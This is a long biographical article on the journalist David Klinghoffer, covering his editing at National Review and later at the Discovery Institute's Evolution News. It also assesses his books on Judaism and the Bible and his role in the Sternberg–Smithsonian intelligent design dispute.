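# David Klinghoffer: From National Review to the Discovery Institute's Evolution News

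## Who is David Klinghoffer, and how did he start at National Review?

David Klinghoffer (born 1965) is an American journalist, the author of several books on Judaism and the Bible, and the editor of the intelligent design movement's main news site, which was called Evolution News until September 2025 and is now Science and Culture Today. He is a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle think tank that leads the movement. Earlier, he ran the book pages of National Review, the conservative magazine that William F. Buckley Jr. founded in 1955. He trained in literature and religion and calls himself one of the institute's non-scientists. When he writes about biology, he reports other people's ideas.

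### Intelligent design and the Discovery Institute

Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things and the universe. Its advocates argue from biology and physics. The biochemist Michael Behe proposed in 1996 that certain structures in the cell, such as the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail, stop working if any one part is missing. Natural selection keeps only changes that are useful at the time, so he reasoned that it could not have built such a structure piece by piece. Stephen Meyer, a philosopher of science at the Discovery Institute, argues that a mind is the best explanation for the long strings of functional information in DNA, because in all human experience such strings come from minds.

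Young-earth creationists read Genesis as history and conclude from it that the Earth is roughly six to ten thousand years old. Intelligent design does not specify the Earth's age. Behe accepts that the Earth is billions of years old and that humans share ancestry with other animals. Design advocates also hold that the biological evidence cannot identify the designer, though most of them believe it is God.

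Scientific bodies do not accept intelligent design as science. The board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science resolved in 2002 that the movement had offered no credible evidence against evolutionary theory, and the US National Academy of Sciences groups intelligent design with creationism as an untestable claim. In response to Behe's argument, biologists say that the parts of a complex structure may have had other functions earlier, so selection never had to build the whole structure for its present use.

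In 2004, the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, required that biology pupils hear a statement pointing them to a textbook on intelligent design. Eleven parents sued. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, decided in December 2005, the federal judge John E. Jones III held that intelligent design is not science. He wrote that it admits supernatural causes, treats any gap in evolutionary theory as evidence for design, and makes criticisms of evolution that scientists had already refuted. He also relied on drafts of the textbook, which replaced the word "creationists" with "design proponents" soon after the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 against laws requiring creation science in schools. He concluded that the policy breached the constitutional bar on establishing a religion. Dover's voters had by then replaced most of the board, and the new members did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

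The Discovery Institute had advised against Dover's policy before the trial. Afterwards, its fellows argued that a trial judge is not competent to define science, and that inferring an intelligent cause does not mean inferring a supernatural one. Their first point has some force, since some philosophers who reject intelligent design also doubt that any sharp test separates science from everything else. But it does not help them much, because biologists had rejected intelligent design on the evidence well before a court considered it.

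Bruce Chapman, a former Reagan administration official, and the writer George Gilder founded the Discovery Institute in the early 1990s. One of its several programmes, started in 1996 to promote intelligent design, is now the Center for Science and Culture. A fundraising plan that leaked in 1999 set the programme the goal of defeating scientific materialism, the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. In *How Brown Turned Me into a Right Wing Religious Conservative*, a 2008 essay for Brown Alumni Magazine, Klinghoffer cheerfully called the institute "probably the country's most hated think tank."

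### From Brown to National Review

Klinghoffer arrived at Brown University in 1983 as a socialist, with a poster of Karl Marx over his bed. By the following summer he was a youth delegate at the Republican convention that renominated Ronald Reagan. He says the campus provoked him. Fashionable humanities scholars were accusing classic authors of racism and sexism, and the more he heard that the Western tradition held no truth, the more he wanted to look for it there. A fellow student suggested instead that he was a contrarian who would say the opposite of whatever the people around him said. Klinghoffer reports that he laughed and half-agreed.

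From his second year, Klinghoffer was the only conservative columnist on the Brown Daily Herald. His first column described a visit to the university's Third World Center, where a young woman had turned him and a friend away from a meeting with Brown's president because, as he tells it, they were white. He cited Martin Luther King Jr. and attacked exclusively black fraternities and the separate tables in the dining hall. Angry letters followed. A dean reprimanded him and appointed a student committee to oversee his work as a counsellor to first-year students. He says he enjoyed almost every minute of it.

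Meanwhile he was studying Greek and Latin. He graduated magna cum laude in 1987 with an A.B. in comparative literature and religious studies, according to his Salvo contributor's page, *David Klinghoffer*. He planned an academic career. In ID the Future's *David Klinghoffer Reads From His New Book Plato's Revenge* (2025), a recording of the introduction to his latest book, he recalls that he was due to begin a doctorate in Columbia's classics department that September. Over the summer, National Review offered him the post of assistant literary editor because of his clippings from the Herald, he told Brown Alumni Magazine. He deferred Columbia for a year and never went.

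The literary editor of an opinion magazine runs the back pages. With an assistant's help, he chooses which new books to review, finds reviewers, and edits their work. The job suits a generalist with opinions. At National Review, it put Klinghoffer, a graduate in literature and religion, in charge of what a large part of the American right heard about new books. He remembers the office in those years as a haven of traditional-minded Catholics.

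It is harder to establish when Klinghoffer held his posts than which posts he held. If the offer came in the summer after he graduated, as he says, he started in 1987. He then left and came back. In *A Pilgrim's Progress*, a review of Klinghoffer's memoir in the Washington Examiner, Orthodox Union lawyer Nathan Diament mentions a "first stint" at the magazine in New York and then a move to Washington, D.C. Diament also says Klinghoffer had been affiliated with Orthodox Judaism for seven years, beginning in Washington. The memoir came out in 1998, so Klinghoffer had probably left New York by about 1992.

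It is unclear when he returned, but he was on the staff again by 1998. Two reviews of the memoir give his title as literary editor, Sarah Blustain's *The Lord Will Gather Me In* (1999) in Salon in January and *A Conversion Story in a Different Key* (1999) in Christianity Today in March. In August 2003, a hostile post at Antiwar.com, *David Klinghoffer* (2003), called him a frequent contributor to National Review, which suggests that he had left the staff. Salvo also lists him as a former senior editor, without dates, and it is unclear whether he held that title alongside the literary editorship or after it.

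### A quarrel in First Things

Klinghoffer's most criticized piece from these years was "Anti-Semitism Without Anti-Semites", an essay published in April 1998 in First Things, an ecumenical monthly on religion and public life. He wrote that America probably had less hostility to Jews than any other country ever had, yet American Jews were preoccupied with anti-Semitism and the Holocaust. He argued that Jews who had stopped keeping the Torah had a guilty conscience, which they avoided by thinking of themselves as blameless victims. He thought the Jews of the Bible had understood Gentile hostility better, because they took it as a sign of God's displeasure with the whole community.

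In one paragraph, he applied this to the Holocaust. He wrote that it would be presumptuous to assert that God caused or allowed it to punish European Jews for their secularism, but more presumptuous to assert that God had no such purpose.

The magazine published the replies and his answer over nine pages as *David Klinghoffer and His Critics* (1998). David Novak, a scholar of Jewish thought and a member of the magazine's editorial board, called the article evil. He objected that only a prophet can say what God has done in history, and that the Talmud teaches that prophecy ended with the Second Temple. Elliott Abrams, a former Reagan official who had himself criticised American Jews for venerating the Holocaust, called the argument blasphemy. Kenneth Jacobson of the Anti-Defamation League disputed the premise. He cited a 1992 survey in which about one in five Americans held anti-Semitic views,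 and a count of more than 1,500 anti-Semitic incidents in 1997.

The most damaging letter came from David Osachy of the Reconstructionist Rabbinical College. He pointed out that the Nazis destroyed the most traditionally pious communities in Europe while the liberal and secular Jews of America were unharmed, so a punishment for secularism would have struck almost exactly the wrong people. He added that by February 1942 Kalonymus Shapira, a Hasidic rabbi in the Warsaw Ghetto, had already rejected the idea that the suffering was punishment. Divine punishment is supposed to bring Jews back to God, but Nazi cruelty was making prayer and study harder. In a sermon that month, Shapira taught instead that God weeps with the Jew who suffers.

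Klinghoffer answered that he had expressly declined to say what God intended. That is accurate, but he had also ranked the two presumptions, and his critics objected to that ranking. He countered Jacobson's figures with the everyday experience of American Jews, which is a weak reply to a survey. He did not address Osachy's point about who had died or mention Shapira.

Klinghoffer had a stronger answer for the critics who cited Scripture. Hillel Fradkin and Jon Levenson had named biblical enemies, among them Amalek and Haman, whose attacks on the Jews seem undeserved. Klinghoffer conceded that he should have drawn on the oral tradition, the rabbinic teaching that accompanies the written text, and then did so. Amalek attacks at Rephidim. In a midrash, the name is a contraction of Hebrew words meaning that the Israelites had loosened their grip on the Torah. In the Talmud, the Jews of Haman's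 time were at fault for enjoying a wicked king's feast. These sources show that Klinghoffer's reading has old roots, but they don't answer Novak's question of whether anyone may extend it to the twentieth century.

He remarked that nothing since his column on the Third World Center had brought him so many adjectives. He complained that nearly all the letter writers addressed one paragraph and ignored his main theme.

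Klinghoffer had already faulted Novak's book on Jewish-Christian dialogue for never properly explaining what "dialogue" meant, in an undated review for Chronicles, another conservative magazine. A second Chronicles review, of a novel by David Slavitt, opens by discussing the problem of suffering and Rabbi Harold Kushner's bestseller *When Bad Things Happen to Good People*. The First Things essay also criticized Kushner's view that God grieves with people who suffer but does not send their suffering.

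### The Forward and the move to Seattle

After National Review, Klinghoffer wrote more under his own name. From about 2002 he contributed to The Forward, a New York weekly that began in 1897 as a Yiddish socialist daily and still had a largely liberal readership. His columns there tend to open with an old text and apply it to the week's news. In one, he uses the Talmudic saying that a man envies everyone except his son and his student to discuss foreign hostility to America during the Iraq war. In another, he quotes the rabbinic saying that everything is in the Torah, and takes "everything" to include American plans for postwar Iraq. After Prince Harry wore a Nazi costume in January 2005, Klinghoffer used the incident to write about the priestly duties of the Jews.

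Klinghoffer's conclusions usually leaned right. In a column prompted by a dispute over a tent city in "the Seattle suburb where I live," he argued that the Bible makes individuals responsible for supporting the poor, though many Jews and Christians assume it makes this a public responsibility. The Antiwar.com post quotes him using Maimonides, the twelfth-century legal authority, to similar effect. Maimonides ruled that a king may fight a war of choice for his nation's "greatness" and "reputation" if a court of 71 sages consents. Klinghoffer argued that reputation is itself a defence, because a country that tolerates violence against its citizens invites more. The post criticized this as a selective reading in the service of neoconservative policy, and relying on one medieval ruling does leave the argument open to that charge.

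The column had regular opponents. My Jewish Learning's *Klinghoffer Watch* (2007) had reached at least its fourth instalment by April 2007. The blogger objected most to Klinghoffer's criticism of Gershom Scholem, the leading modern historian of Jewish mysticism. Scholem had concluded that a thirteenth-century Spaniard wrote most of the Zohar, which tradition credits to a second-century rabbi.

Klinghoffer had evidently moved west by the middle of the decade, though the reference to a Seattle suburb is one of the few clues to the date. Soon after his 2005 book on the Jewish rejection of Jesus, Claremont Review of Books' *David Klinghoffer* identified him as a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute. He apparently started there outside the intelligent design programme, since the publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *David Klinghoffer*, places him in a programme called Religion, Liberty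 & Public Life. That suited the work he was already doing. But by August 2005 he was also writing about intelligent design for National Review, and one of his last pieces for The Forward, "Breaking the Cease-Fire Between Science and Religion", from the Obama years, compares the relation between religion and science to a doomed marriage.

### Old sources over new opinion

In the introduction he read for ID the Future, Klinghoffer calls intellectual life a form of archaeology, digging for wisdom in ancient sources. He says his children grew up hearing that some people regard modern opinions as the winners of a kind of natural selection among ideas, so that newer means better. He looks at contemporary life and concludes the opposite.

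The Jewish name for his view is *yeridat hadorot*, the decline of the generations. In rabbinic thought, each generation is further from the revelation at Sinai than the one before, so later authorities defer to earlier ones. According to a saying in the Talmud, if the earlier sages were like angels, we are like men, and if they were like men, we are like donkeys. Klinghoffer applies the idea to humanity in general. He says that people are not getting wiser and that anyone can confirm this by observing the world.

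That is a lot to base on observation. The old books still in print are also a selection, since most books of their time have dropped out, so comparing Plato with today's average opinion is unfair. Jewish tradition is also divided on this question. Osachy's 1998 letter had invoked a different rabbinic principle, *halakha k'vatraei*, under which the law follows the later authorities. The usual reason is that they knew the earlier arguments and could weigh them.

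Despite this preference, Klinghoffer does not oppose new research as such. He was drawn to Richard Sternberg, the biologist whose theory of a partly immaterial genome is the subject of *Plato's Revenge*, because Sternberg used current molecular biology but was also suspicious enough of novelty to look for forerunners in Plato and Goethe. Klinghoffer repeats with approval a remark by Craig Holdrege of the Nature Institute, which works to revive Goethe's approach to science. When people tell Holdrege that science needs to move beyond Goethe, he partly agrees, but adds that in important ways science has not yet reached Goethe.

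## What do his books on Judaism and the Bible argue?

Between 1998 and 2011, Klinghoffer wrote five books on Judaism and the Bible and co-wrote a sixth with Senator Joseph Lieberman. His trust in ancient sources shapes all six. He reads the Bible through rabbinic commentary, and from 2007 he also used the Bible to criticise modern America. Catalogues give different dates and subtitles for some of the books, partly because they list paperbacks as first editions.

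| Title and subtitle | First edition | Variants in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lord Will Gather Me In: My Journey to Jewish Orthodoxy* | Free Press, 1998 | 1999 |
| *The Discovery of God: Abraham and the Birth of Monotheism* | Doubleday, March 2003 | 2004 |
| *Why the Jews Rejected Jesus: The Turning Point in Western History* | Doubleday, March 2005 | 2006; "The Turning Point in Jewish History" |
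| *Shattered Tablets: Why We Ignore the Ten Commandments at Our Peril* | Doubleday, August 2007 | "Why America Ignores the Ten Commandments at Its Peril" |
| *How Would God Vote?: Why the Bible Commands You to Be a Conservative* | Doubleday, June 2008 | None found |
| *The Gift of Rest: Rediscovering the Beauty of the Sabbath* (with Lieberman) | Howard Books, 2011 | 2012 |

Richard Bernstein reviewed the memoir in the New York Times on 16 December 1998, which supports the earlier date. The odd subtitle for the 2005 book appears in a review from the time, Publishers Weekly's *Why the Jews Rejected Jesus*, but the library record of the first edition has "Western history" in the subtitle.

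### Conversion as an argument

*The Lord Will Gather Me In* follows Klinghoffer from Reform Judaism, the liberal denomination of his adoptive parents, to Orthodoxy, which treats traditional Jewish law as binding. According to Nathan Diament in the Washington Examiner, his search began in eighth grade, when he read in an introduction to Judaism that a boy adopted from a non-Jewish mother is not Jewish unless he converts. He first converted through the Conservative movement, which stands between Reform and Orthodoxy, and found it "effortless". He thought Conservative Jews wanted both to profess an ancient faith and to adjust it to modern life. He later converted to Orthodoxy after months of study.

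He uses the story to argue that Judaism rests on truth, not ancestry. In one scene, quoted in Christianity Today, he asks a Reform rabbi what happened at Mount Sinai, where the Bible says God gave Moses the Torah. The rabbi isn't sure and doesn't think it matters much. Klinghoffer traces the rest of the rabbi's outlook to that answer. Elsewhere he says the mistake of "tribal" Judaism is to believe that "blood will persevere in the absence of belief."

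Jacob Neusner, a prolific scholar of rabbinic Judaism, reviewed the memoir for Chronicles and disclosed that he had taught Klinghoffer at Brown. He knew of no finer statement of the condition of Judaism in American religious writing. He also noted that Klinghoffer was hard on Orthodox Jews who follow the rules without asking what they mean, and he expected many of them to doubt that Klinghoffer's own position was Orthodox. Bernstein's review was headlined "A Secular Jew Feeds a Hunger on a Spiritual Journey", which emphasizes need rather than the truth Klinghoffer had stressed.

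Other Jewish reviewers found him uncharitable to less observant Jews. One objected that he was applying Christian categories, since Judaism has always been more about practice and community than belief. That is overstated, because Maimonides drew up thirteen principles of faith. But Orthodox law does count the child of a Jewish mother as a Jew whatever the child believes, and this rule about descent started Klinghoffer's search.

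### Abraham through the rabbis

Klinghoffer's *The Discovery of God* is a biography of Abraham as the founder of monotheism. Genesis contains little material for a biography. In chapter 12, God makes Abraham enormous promises, and readers have long wondered what he had done to deserve them. Harvard Magazine's *The Evolution of Abraham* (2004) describes this puzzle.

Klinghoffer fills the gap from Midrash, the rabbis' collected interpretations of scripture, in which King Nimrod throws Abraham into a furnace for refusing to accept paganism and God rescues him. Klinghoffer explains that Abraham had known God only through his intellect until the rescue gave him a relationship with God. Drawing on archaeology for the setting, he describes Amorite nomads sweeping over the declining civilisation of Sumer and suggests that the upheaval made room for new ideas. In the first chapter, which the bookseller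 Powell's reproduces, he follows Jewish tradition in placing Abraham's birth at Cuthah, near Baghdad, where a mound has the Arabic name Tell Ibrahim. The name is weak evidence, since Jewish and Muslim stories about Abraham overlap, as he acknowledges.

His case for using these sources depends on the theory that the Bible's written text is cryptic by design and that God gave an oral explanation with it, which the rabbis later wrote down. If so, the furnace story is part of the original record, even though Genesis leaves it out.

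Academic historians start by asking when someone wrote a source and what that person could have known. In Kavvanah's *Interview with Prof. Jacob Wright of Emory University* (2013), Wright, a biblical scholar, says that most people in his field are completely convinced that many generations of authors produced the Torah. They attribute its repetitions and contradictions to different authors, while Klinghoffer reads them as clues to its hidden meaning. The classic rabbinic collections date from more than two thousand years after Klinghoffer thinks Abraham lived. Scholars trace the furnace story to Genesis, where God says that he brought Abraham out of Ur, a city whose name can also mean "fire" in Hebrew.

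Some scholars have defended a historical core in the Abraham stories. William Foxwell Albright, the leading American archaeologist of the ancient Near East in his day, and his students pointed to names like Abram in texts from the early second millennium BCE, according to COJS's *What Abraham, Jacob and Joseph Might Have Known, c. 1850-1500 BCE*. Critics replied in the 1970s that the names and customs fit later periods too. Even if Albright was right about the setting, that would not show what Abraham believed. A Church Times reviewer of Thomas Römer's *The Invention of God* called the evidence that Abraham and Moses were not monotheists "overwhelming".

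In a passage that Lila Arzua quotes in the Washington Examiner's *Father of Faith* (2003), Klinghoffer wrote that if Abraham wasn't a monotheist, consistency requires us to "give up any faith in the religions that arise from the Bible." That explains why he wants the tradition to be accurate, but it isn't evidence for the tradition's accuracy. Many religious Jews and Christians think monotheism developed gradually, and they keep their faith.

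A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found *The Discovery of God* "fruitful if sometimes exasperating". Rochelle Furstenberg, in Jewish Journal's *Finding a Kindred Spirit in a Patriarch* (2003), wrote that Klinghoffer is not a fundamentalist but "uses Midrash in a fundamentalist manner." That seems right, because Klinghoffer often treats stories as fact when other religious readers take them as symbolic.

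### Why the Jews rejected Jesus

The oral tradition is also central to *Why the Jews Rejected Jesus*, Klinghoffer's most ambitious religious book. He argues that Jesus accepted the written Torah but treated the oral one as a human addition, and taught on his own authority instead of citing earlier sages. In WORLD's *Jews and Jesus*, the evangelical editor Marvin Olasky praises this part of the book and gives the example of Jesus letting his followers pluck grain on the Sabbath.

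Klinghoffer has a good argument that the written text needs some explanation. The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath, for instance, but doesn't fully define work. But it doesn't follow that the rabbis' definition goes back to Sinai.

He also applies a messianic test taken from Ezekiel and other prophets. CJF Ministries' *A Response to David Klinghoffer's "Why the Jews Rejected Jesus"* lists its six conditions: the exiles return, a messianic king reigns, Jews scrupulously keep the commandments under a new covenant, peace becomes permanent, a new temple stands, and the nations recognise God. None of this happened in Jesus's lifetime. Christians usually reply that Jesus will fulfil the conditions when he returns, which no one can check in advance.

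Klinghoffer says that the resurrection proves Jesus's authority only to people who already accept his right to reinterpret scripture. *Why The Jews Did or Did Not Reject Jesus*, a review in First Things, calls the whole argument circular because it amounts to saying that Jews reject Jesus because they are already Jews. But the review also says that Christians begin with an encounter with Christ and read the Hebrew Bible in light of it. This is close to Klinghoffer's own description of Christians, though he and the reviewer disagree about whether reading the Bible this way is a fault.

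### A history without Christianity

The book's subtitle refers to a thought experiment about what would have happened if the Jews had said yes. It runs in four steps:

1. Tens or hundreds of thousands of Jews follow Jesus in his lifetime. His movement stays within Judaism and keeps circumcision, the Sabbath, the dietary laws and the rules of family purity, which govern sex between husband and wife.
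2. Few gentiles join, because these laws demand too much.
3. The movement dies out with other Jewish sects after the Romans destroy Jerusalem in the year 70, and Europe never becomes Christian.
4. Islam arises roughly as it did and finds no comparable faith in Europe to stop it.

Klinghoffer concludes that anyone who values Western civilisation, including the United States, should thank the Jews for refusing.

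The First Things reviewer doubted that most Jews rejected Jesus. By his figures, the Roman Empire had about six million Jews in the first century, but by the fourth or fifth perhaps only a few hundred thousand, and at most a million, identified as Jews. He suggested that most of the others had become Christians. Ancient population figures are rough, and war and assimilation could explain much of the decline. Still, Klinghoffer concedes that most Jews alive in Jesus's time had never heard of him.

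Klinghoffer argues that a Jewish following would have kept the movement within Jewish law, and he relies on a decision that church leaders made in 49 CE. In Bookselling This Week's *Klinghoffer on Judaism, Christianity, and the Elephant in the Room*, he says that they dropped Jewish observance for new believers while Jews were "overwhelmingly and violently" rejecting the apostle Paul. But the timing doesn't establish that the rejection caused the decision. In Acts 15, the New Testament account of the meeting, Peter argues that gentiles had already received the Holy Spirit without the law, and nobody mentions Jewish rejection.

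Bruce Chilton, a professor of religion at Bard College, raised a deeper objection in The Forward's *Exploring What Binds –– and Divides –– Jews and Christians*. He wrote that every major figure in the early Christian movement, including Jesus and his brother James, thought the Torah of Moses was not permanent. On that view, a larger Jewish following might not have preserved the law. The evidence is mixed, since Acts also describes thousands of Jewish believers in Jerusalem who were zealous for the law. Chilton admired Klinghoffer's prose and thought him "profoundly right" that the later Jewish answer to Christianity was the eternal Torah. But he called Klinghoffer's reading of scholarship "patchy and dated" and complained that he portrayed James as a follower of Paul when James was Paul's "nemesis". Mark Nanos, a scholar of Paul, also disagreed with Klinghoffer, writing in a Jewish Book Council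 review that Christianity separated from Judaism later than Klinghoffer supposes, and for different reasons.

The claim that Jewish law would have kept most gentiles away is the best supported of the four. Ancient writers mention "God-fearers", gentiles who attended synagogues without taking on the whole law, and circumcision was painful and risky for adult men. Neusner (2006), in his review of *Why the Jews Rejected Jesus*, offered three counterexamples. The Maccabees made Galilee Jewish, but by Neusner's own account they gave the Galileans a choice between circumcision and death. The cult of Mithras flourished despite a bath in ox blood, though historians now usually assign that rite to the cult of Cybele. Islam is a much stronger example. It became a mass religion despite its dietary rules, five daily prayers, pilgrimage and circumcision, though it also had an empire within decades, which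 the followers of Jesus did not. Demanding laws would probably have slowed the growth of a Jewish Christianity, but need not have kept it small forever.

Klinghoffer's prediction that the movement would have died after the year 70 fits badly with his premise that it would have had up to hundreds of thousands of members. The historian Josephus counted only about six thousand Pharisees, and rabbinic Judaism, which grew largely out of their tradition, survived the same war. Klinghoffer also assumes that the war would have happened anyway, but a large following for a teacher who told people to love their enemies might have made revolt less likely. Neusner attributes Judaism's defeat in the competition to politics, namely the two failed revolts against Rome and Constantine's conversion to Christianity.

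The argument about Islam has the least support. Klinghoffer assumes that the seventh century would have unfolded as it did even if the previous six had been different. Yet the Quran honours Jesus as the Messiah and disputes Christian doctrine at length, so without Christianity Islam would have been a different religion, if it had arisen at all. Christianity was also not a dependable barrier to Muslim conquest. Within about a century of Muhammad's death, Muslim armies had taken Christian Syria, Egypt, North Africa and most of Spain. Klinghoffer calls a Europe without Christianity "a spiritual vacuum", but pagan Europe had its own religions and armies.

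He does hedge, with phrases like "quite conceivably" and "might very well". Even if each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 24 percent chance. Kirkus Reviews (2004) was too harsh in calling it "singularly silly", because it makes readers ask why gentiles joined one Jewish movement in such numbers, but it doesn't justify the book's subtitle.

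Klinghoffer ends with theology, suggesting that Jews reject Jesus because of "something distinct about the Jewish soul" and that they serve as priests to a congregation of Christians and Muslims. Neusner called this thesis racist, though he also called the book the most intellectually ambitious he knew on its topic. He asked how gentiles could convert, or Jews become Buddhists, if belief followed from a Jewish nature. The question is especially awkward for Klinghoffer, a convert who had written that blood means little without belief. He could appeal to the rabbinic idea that the souls of future converts were present at Sinai, but that would explain only the converts, not the Jews who leave.

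### From scripture to politics

In *Shattered Tablets*, Klinghoffer turned from history to American society. He starts from the tradition that Moses received the Ten Commandments on two tablets of five. The first five concern God and the second five, other people. The Mechilta, an early rabbinic commentary, pairs them across, so that the first commandment stands beside the sixth, against murder. In the opening chapter, which the publisher reproduces on its page for Random House's *Shattered Tablets*, Klinghoffer reads each pair as a prediction. A culture that reveres the first commandment will also obey the sixth, and so on down the tablets. (He describes the seventh as the ban on stealing, but in the Jewish numbering he follows, it is the ban on adultery.)

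Reading the pairs as predictions lets Klinghoffer draw a conservative conclusion from the text, that secularism causes crime and cruelty and public religion is therefore a matter of public safety. The Mechilta supports this less than he suggests, because some of its pairs run the other way. In one, a thief will end up swearing falsely. Klinghoffer uses the United States as his test case, but one country can't test a claim about countries in general. Sweden and Denmark are much less religious than the United States and have far lower murder rates.

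Much of Klinghoffer's evidence in *Shattered Tablets* comes from around Seattle, which he said had an "advanced case of moral retardation". The Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that for every bad example from Seattle one could find ten good ones, but found his criticism of American individualism compelling.

*How Would God Vote?* applies scripture to about twenty political issues. Klinghoffer rejects government by priests but thinks voters should take their values from the Bible. He asks, in a passage on the book's Open Library page, "are we not all theocrats now?" He usually draws a value from a biblical law and applies it to American policy. For example, he concludes from ancient Israel's laws on resident aliens that a country should welcome immigrants who meet moral conditions.

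His conclusions are less predictable than the subtitle suggests. He finds biblical support for gun control and affirmative action, and he opposes a neoconservative foreign policy. According to *How Should Jews Vote?* (2008), a review on the Orthodox blog Hirhurim, he thinks God would be indifferent to school prayer and would have the law punish abortion only from the fortieth day. The reviewer had expected Republican talking points and was pleasantly surprised.

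Klinghoffer repeats the argument of his Forward column that helping the poor is a duty of individuals. He can find "nowhere in Scripture" a command for the state to do it. The reviewer pointed out that Jewish communities supported their poor collectively for centuries on the basis of the same Bible. The Talmud lets charity collectors compel payment. This is a serious problem for Klinghoffer because elsewhere he insists on reading the Bible through rabbinic tradition, and here that tradition supports his opponents' view.

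Two of those opponents, Larry Yudelson and Yori Yanover, published a book-length reply, *How Would God Really Vote* (Ben Yehuda Press), which argues from the Torah and Talmud for voting liberal. Yanover wrote in The Jewish Press (2012) that he had no quarrel with conservatism but "couldn't stomach the liberties" Klinghoffer took with rabbinic tradition. Both sides found support in the same texts, so the Bible alone cannot explain either book's conclusions.

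*The Gift of Rest*, which Klinghoffer co-wrote with Lieberman, is gentler. Lieberman, an Orthodox Jew and the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2000, narrates the book, so its opinions are his. The chapters follow the Sabbath from Friday afternoon to Saturday night, and in the last he invites readers of any faith to make a Sabbath of their own. He breaks the usual restrictions when lives or the welfare of a community depend on it.

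In First Things' *Heaven and Everything Else*, the Orthodox scholar Shalom Carmy compared the book with Abraham Joshua Heschel's *The Sabbath*. He wrote that Heschel had played down the legal restrictions, while Lieberman was better at conveying the burdens, as when he describes walking four miles to the Capitol in torrential rain to vote on a Friday night. Carmy was still sceptical of recommending the Sabbath for its natural benefits. His objection is also the title of Mosaic's *The Sabbath Is an End in Itself* (2019).

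### A text with a key

The books share the idea that the Bible needs a key from outside the written text. In the memoir, Klinghoffer tells the rabbis examining him that God's will is in "the written Torah, the oral Torah, and the rabbinic tradition." In *Why the Jews Rejected Jesus*, he calls the Pentateuch "a cryptic document, a coded text", and in *Shattered Tablets* he says he will rely on "the oldest tradition, that of Judaism". The idea somewhat resembles the one about DNA in *Plato's Revenge*. The weakness of relying on tradition is that the rabbis disagreed constantly, so a writer who picks one sage's reading still has to explain why he passed over the others.

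The books also share an opponent, secularism. Klinghoffer told Furstenberg that Abraham grew up amid decaying paganism and that he himself grew up amid "secular liberalism". He told Bookselling This Week that Jews and Christians face a common enemy in "the religion of secularism".

*Shattered Tablets* (2007) opens at a talk in Seattle by the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose audience Klinghoffer presents as a protest rally against the first commandment. He calls the outlook he heard there materialism, and Darwinism "a prime example" of it. He then cites Ovadiah Sforno, an Italian rabbi born around 1470, on why God introduces himself in that commandment as the one who freed Israel from Egypt and not as the creator. Sforno reasoned that people can explain parts of creation by natural causes, but only a miracle explains the Exodus. This argument works only for readers who already believe the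 Exodus happened as the Bible tells it. For Klinghoffer, Sforno's reasoning makes the dispute over Darwin an old Jewish one. The Talmud's word for a materialist is *apicorus*, from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, and Klinghoffer writes that the rabbis urged believers to learn how to answer such a person.

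## How did he come to edit Evolution News, and what does he do there?

Klinghoffer came to the site through opinion journalism. In January 2005, two months before his book on the Jewish rejection of Jesus appeared, he brought national attention to a dispute at a Washington museum. Richard Sternberg, the biologist at the centre of the dispute, later became the subject of *Plato's Revenge*.

### The Sternberg case

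Sternberg has two doctorates in biology. In 2004 he worked for the National Institutes of Health and was an unpaid research associate at the Smithsonian's National Museum of Natural History. He also edited the Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington, which had close ties to the museum and mostly published papers describing and classifying species. That August, in one of his last issues, he published an article by Stephen Meyer on the Cambrian explosion, when, about 530 million years ago, many of the main animal body plans appeared. Meyer argued that natural selection had too little time to produce the genetic information these animals needed, and that intelligent design was a better explanation.

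The society's council disowned the article within five weeks. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which opposes intelligent design, published the council's statements. In the first (*BSW repudiates Meyer*), the council complained that neither it nor the associate editors had known about the article beforehand. In the second (*BSW Strengthens Statement Repudiating Meyer Paper*), it added that Sternberg had handled the whole review himself and that the article fell below the journal's scientific standards.

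Klinghoffer took Sternberg's side in "The Branding of a Heretic", a Wall Street Journal article of 28 January 2005 that Aish reprints. His main source was a complaint Sternberg had filed with the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees from reprisals. A curator he spoke to broadly confirmed one part of it. Jonathan Coddington, the zoology department chairman whom Klinghoffer portrayed as the villain, did not return his repeated phone messages. Six days after publication, Coddington answered in a comment on a pro-evolution blog. *A Second Dimension to "Sternberg vs. Smithsonian"* (The Panda's Thumb, 2005) reproduces the comment in full.

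Two official inquiries followed. James McVay, a lawyer at the Office of Special Counsel, wrote to Sternberg in August 2005 that museum officials had created a hostile work environment to force him out. McVay could not act on this because Sternberg was not a Smithsonian employee (Agres, *Smithsonian "discriminated" against scientist*). Staff for Mark Souder, a Republican congressman who supported intelligent design, then read the museum's emails. They published their findings as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Intolerance and the Politicization of Science at the Smithsonian* (2006), though the committee never adopted them. The staff credited Klinghoffer's article with first bringing the case to public attention.

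| Point in dispute | Klinghoffer's account | The reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The article passed it | The society: no associate editor reviewed the article | Souder's staff: three scientists reviewed it |
| Office and keys | Coddington told Sternberg in October to give up both | Coddington: a reorganisation of 20 offices began before publication, and Sternberg never lost access | Coddington first asked him to move on 28 July, a week before publication; McVay found that he later lost his master key |
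| Religion and politics | Coddington asked a colleague about both | Coddington: he told staff that private beliefs were irrelevant | A colleague's memo confirms that he asked whether Sternberg was religious |
| Pressure to leave | Coddington admitted singling him out | Coddington: he promised to treat Sternberg as a respected scientist | Coddington's emails discuss asking him to resign |

The emails are the best evidence, because museum staff wrote them before the dispute became public. On 13 September 2004 Coddington wrote that he could find no legal basis for ending Sternberg's appointment, but that they could "verbally ask him to do the right thing and resign". In October he planned to tell Sternberg that anyone with class would desist or leave. This is hard to reconcile with his public assurance that Sternberg's editorial decisions did not matter in the workplace. But the same report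 supports Coddington about the first office move, which he had requested before anyone at the museum knew of Meyer's article.

Critics distrusted both inquiries. A blogger at The Panda's Thumb pointed out in *The Office of Sternberg Coddling* (2006) that McVay was a political appointee with no background in employment law, and that whistleblower groups had accused his superior, Scott Bloch, of running the office for partisan ends. This is a good reason to discount McVay's conclusions, but not the emails, which the museum itself supplied.

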